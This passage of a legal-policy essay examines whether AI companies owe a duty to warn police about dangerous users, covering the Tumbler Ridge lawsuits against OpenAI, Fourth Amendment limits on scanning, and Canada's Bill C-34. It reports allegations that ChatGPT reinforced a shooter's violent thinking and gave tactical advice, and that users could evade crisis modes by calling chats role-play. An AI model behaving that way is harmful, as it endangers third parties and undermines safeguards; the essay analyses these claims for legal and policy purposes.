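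The analogy to therapists is weakest as an argument for a general duty. It is strongest in a narrow class of cases, where trained staff have read the messages, concluded that the user is dangerous and know who the target is. California's legislature has similarly limited therapists' liability to serious threats against reasonably identifiable victims.

### The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits

The plaintiffs rely on more than a duty to warn. In *오픈AI의 총기폭력 계정 정지, 신고는 안 했는데⋯*, the Korean lawyer 정 (2026) divides their case into two main claims. The first is that OpenAI was negligent because it detected the danger and didn't tell the police. The second is that ChatGPT, particularly the GPT-4o model, was a defective product because it accepted and reinforced violent thinking when it should have discouraged it. Victims and their families also accuse the company of aiding and abetting the shooter.

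The product claim doesn't depend on the *Tarasoff* analogy, because manufacturers already owe a duty to bystanders injured by a defective product. The plaintiffs would have to persuade the court that a chatbot's behaviour counts as a product. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida let such a claim go forward against Character.AI after a teenager's suicide, but that trial court's ruling doesn't bind a court in California.

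The aiding claim is harder. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the US Supreme Court rejected a claim, brought under a federal terrorism law, that social platforms had aided the Islamic State by failing to remove its supporters. Providing a general service and not stopping its misuse was not enough to make them liable. A chatbot that gives one user tactical advice does more than a platform that hosts a post, but the plaintiffs would still need to show that OpenAI, not just its software, knowingly helped.

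#### British Columbia's suit

The province sued OpenAI and Altman in federal court in San Francisco on 21 September 2026. It wants the company to pay costs such as rebuilding the school, and it wants a court order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026).

American courts often refuse to let governments recover the ordinary cost of emergency services from whoever caused the emergency, so part of the province's claim for money may fail. The court order it seeks matters more for other users, because if the province wins it, a judge could set a referral threshold for ChatGPT before any legislature does.

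#### OpenAI's defence

In its September motions, OpenAI first argued that British Columbia's courts, rather than U.S. courts, should hear the cases because the shooting involved the province's police, schools, mental health services and gun rules (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). The witnesses and records are there too. The province answers that the alleged decision not to call the police happened at OpenAI's headquarters. The choice of court could also affect the amount at stake, because Canadian courts cap damages for pain and suffering.

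In a later motion, OpenAI argued that no law required it to tell the police about the shooter. A less redacted version of the motion became public on 7 December, according to IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026). OpenAI accused the plaintiffs of quoting her chats selectively. It said ChatGPT had refused her requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. It also said that after a run of cautious replies in late 2025, she complained about the new version of ChatGPT and wrote that she would switch to another AI tool. Her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90%.

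These figures help OpenAI against the claim that its product encouraged her, although one detailed answer may matter more than hundreds of refusals. They may hurt OpenAI on the negligence claim, because 1,800 refusals are a great many signals, and simply counting them would have brought her to a reviewer's attention. It would be important to know how many of the refusals came from the second account and how many concerned violence.

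OpenAI makes a similar argument in a case over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. It told a federal court that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The claim that it could not have known is harder to make in the Tumbler Ridge cases, where OpenAI's staff had read the messages and discussed calling the police.

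By early December, no court had ruled on the duty to warn in the Tumbler Ridge cases. The 3 December order decided only which documents the public may see. By September, OpenAI faced more than 50 suits over harm to consumers (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits*). An early ruling on its duty to third parties could therefore influence many other suits.

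### Does looking for danger create liability?

OpenAI's June flag is the best evidence against the company. A company that had never checked its users' chats could have argued that it knew nothing. 정 calls this a paradox, because a company that screens conversations may seem to control the risk and may bear more responsibility than one that ignores them.

In 1995, a New York court held that the online service Prodigy could be liable for a user's defamatory post, partly because it moderated its message boards. Congress responded the next year with section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects online services from many claims over users' posts and over good-faith decisions to remove material. It doesn't clearly protect a company that removes a user but doesn't report the user to anyone.

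Monitoring users for violent intent can expose a company to liability, but the risk is easy to exaggerate. Under American tort law, a company that voluntarily takes on a protective task can be liable for doing it carelessly, though usually only if its carelessness increased the danger or somebody relied on its protection. Nobody at the school relied on OpenAI's monitoring, and it would be hard to prove that the ban made an attack more likely. Choosing not to monitor also carries legal risk, since plaintiffs can argue that a product used by so many people in crisis is defective without any safety checks.

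Still, the marginal incentive is bad, because a company's lawyers might prefer software that refuses a request and keeps no record over software that links sessions and sends a reviewer a file. Legislators could correct this with a safe harbour for companies that follow a published procedure, whether or not they call the police. The US already gives companies limited immunity for reporting child abuse material, and under the DSA, hosting services don't lose their liability protection just because they search for illegal content in good faith. 정 recommends that companies set out in advance who decides and by what criteria, and keep a record that nobody can alter. This would help an honest company in court and give plaintiffs better evidence against a careless one.

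### When a company's search becomes the government's

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people from unreasonable searches by the government. It doesn't restrict a company that reads chats for its own reasons and then calls the police. But a private search can count as a government search if the company acts as the government's agent. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court applied the amendment to drug tests by private railways, even where federal rules permitted the tests without requiring them. The Court reasoned that the government had strongly encouraged the tests and wanted the results.

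Courts have mostly treated companies' scans for child abuse images as private searches. In *United States v. Rosenow* (2022), a federal appeals court noted that companies must report the images they find but don't have to look for any. If a law forced AI companies to scan every chat for violent intent, prosecutors could no longer argue that the scans were voluntary. Defence lawyers could then ask judges to exclude the chats and any evidence the police found through them, and a prosecutor might lose the case against a real attacker.

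Mandatory scanning wouldn't automatically be unconstitutional. In *Skinner*, the Court upheld drug tests of railway crews as a reasonable safety measure, but the crews were a small group in a heavily regulated job, and the tests revealed only whether they had taken drugs or alcohol. Scanning the private conversations of everyone who uses a chatbot is much harder to defend. The police could still act in an emergency, because they may enter a home without a warrant to prevent imminent serious injury. A constitutional problem would therefore threaten a later trial more than the rescue.

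Even when a company reports a user voluntarily, police may need a warrant to open material that its staff have not viewed. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google's software had recognised four images as known abuse material and Google had reported them, but no employee had opened the files. The court held that the police officer who opened them needed a warrant. Other appeals courts have disagreed in similar cases. If a company attaches a year of chats to a report when its staff have read only three sessions, officers who read the rest may face the objection that they needed a warrant. A report limited to the relevant messages is safer in court and protects more of the user's privacy.

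### New laws and proposals

#### Canada's Bill C-34

The Canadian government introduced the Safe Social Media Act, Bill C-34, on 10 June 2026. Geist (2026), a law professor at the University of Ottawa, notes that the bill contains no duty to report users to the police, despite pressure after Tumbler Ridge. Companies would instead have to publish the criteria and processes, "if any", that they use to decide when to notify the police about a risk of death or serious injury.

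The bill does require a service to interrupt the chat immediately if a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously harm himself or someone else, and to direct him to a crisis service where a human is available, according to DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada's Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026). The threshold is low, since the intention doesn't have to be credible or imminent. But the rule applies within a single session, so a company could comply without remembering anything from the day before. The hypothetical user would never trigger it, because he never states an intention.

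The interruption could also stop the chatbot from asking useful questions, such as what the man with the rifle means by "soon". The effect will depend largely on how quickly a service has to hand a user over to a person and whether the chatbot may keep talking until that person answers.

Canada's proposed Safe Social Media Act would cover chatbots that can simulate a sustained human-like relationship, but later regulations will specify which services it applies to (McNaughton, Kalinoski and colleagues, *Safe Social Media Act Tabled in the House of Commons*, 2026). Penalties could reach C$10 million or 3% of global revenue, whichever is greater, with higher criminal fines for the worst offences. On 5 December, a parliamentary committee had one day of public testimony left and planned to consider amendments in the new year (MediaPolicy.ca, *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments*,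 2026).

#### The United States and South Korea

The American state laws closest to the subject mostly concern suicide or failures of the AI itself. The table describes the versions passed in 2025.

| Law | Trigger | Required response | Covers a user's threat to others? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **California SB 243** | A user of a companion chatbot expresses suicidal thoughts or self-harm | Refer the user to a crisis service | No |
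| **New York's AI companion law** | A user expresses suicidal thoughts or self-harm | Refer the user to a crisis service | No |
| **California SB 53** | A critical safety incident, such as losing control of a powerful model, poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Inform an authority within 24 hours | Not by itself |

No South Korean statute requires platforms to report plans for ordinary violent crime either, according to 정. The country's product liability law covers only movable goods, so it probably doesn't apply to an online chatbot. A company that voluntarily discloses a user's chats may have to prove that someone's life or body was in urgent danger. Companies therefore risk being accused of negligence if they don't disclose the chats and of violating privacy if they do.

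### Who wants a duty to report?

Niki Sharma, then British Columbia's attorney general, welcomed Bill C-34 in June but said it fell short of what the province had wanted (The Canadian Press, *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says*, 2026). The victims' families are suing for compensation. Premier David Eby said the 30 suits filed in September resulted from OpenAI walking away from mediation, which he called "inexcusable" (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026).

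On 3 December, Prosecutors Against Gun Violence sent letters signed by 21 American state and local prosecutors to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other companies, asking for voluntary changes. The prosecutors want people to review high-risk conversations about firearms and refer serious threats to the police or a mental health crisis team, according to ABC News' *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026). They also want a crisis mode that users can't switch off by calling the conversation role-play.

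The letters don't define a serious threat. Offering a crisis team as an alternative to the police is a good idea, especially for users in distress, though many places have no such team. A letter has no legal force, so it is unlikely by itself to turn the companies into government agents. Regular pressure from the people who would use the evidence in court could strengthen the argument that the companies are acting for the government.

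A legal duty that rewards companies for reporting everything could make work harder for police officers who already struggle to find the urgent CyberTipline reports.

Civil-liberties advocates worry about duties that would make companies monitor everyone. In March, Geist argued that finding dangerous users would almost inevitably mean analysing private conversations, and recalled the widespread criticism of a 2021 government proposal for proactive monitoring and rapid police reporting. Epoch Times' *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* argues that even without a reporting duty, unclear obligations and large fines will push companies to monitor chats and disclose them to the police. The Canadian Civil Liberties Association is concerned that platforms will suppress lawful but controversial expression to avoid fines, according to Global News' *Liberals open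 to amending digital safety bill, minister says* (2026).

The warning about fines is plausible, but Bill C-34 would penalise a company for failing to interrupt a chat, not for failing to call the police. The bill's main weakness is the phrase "if any", which would let a company with no referral criteria comply by saying so. Parliament could require every large chatbot service to have a written referral threshold of its own choosing. This would make the company's decisions easier to check without forcing it to report anyone.
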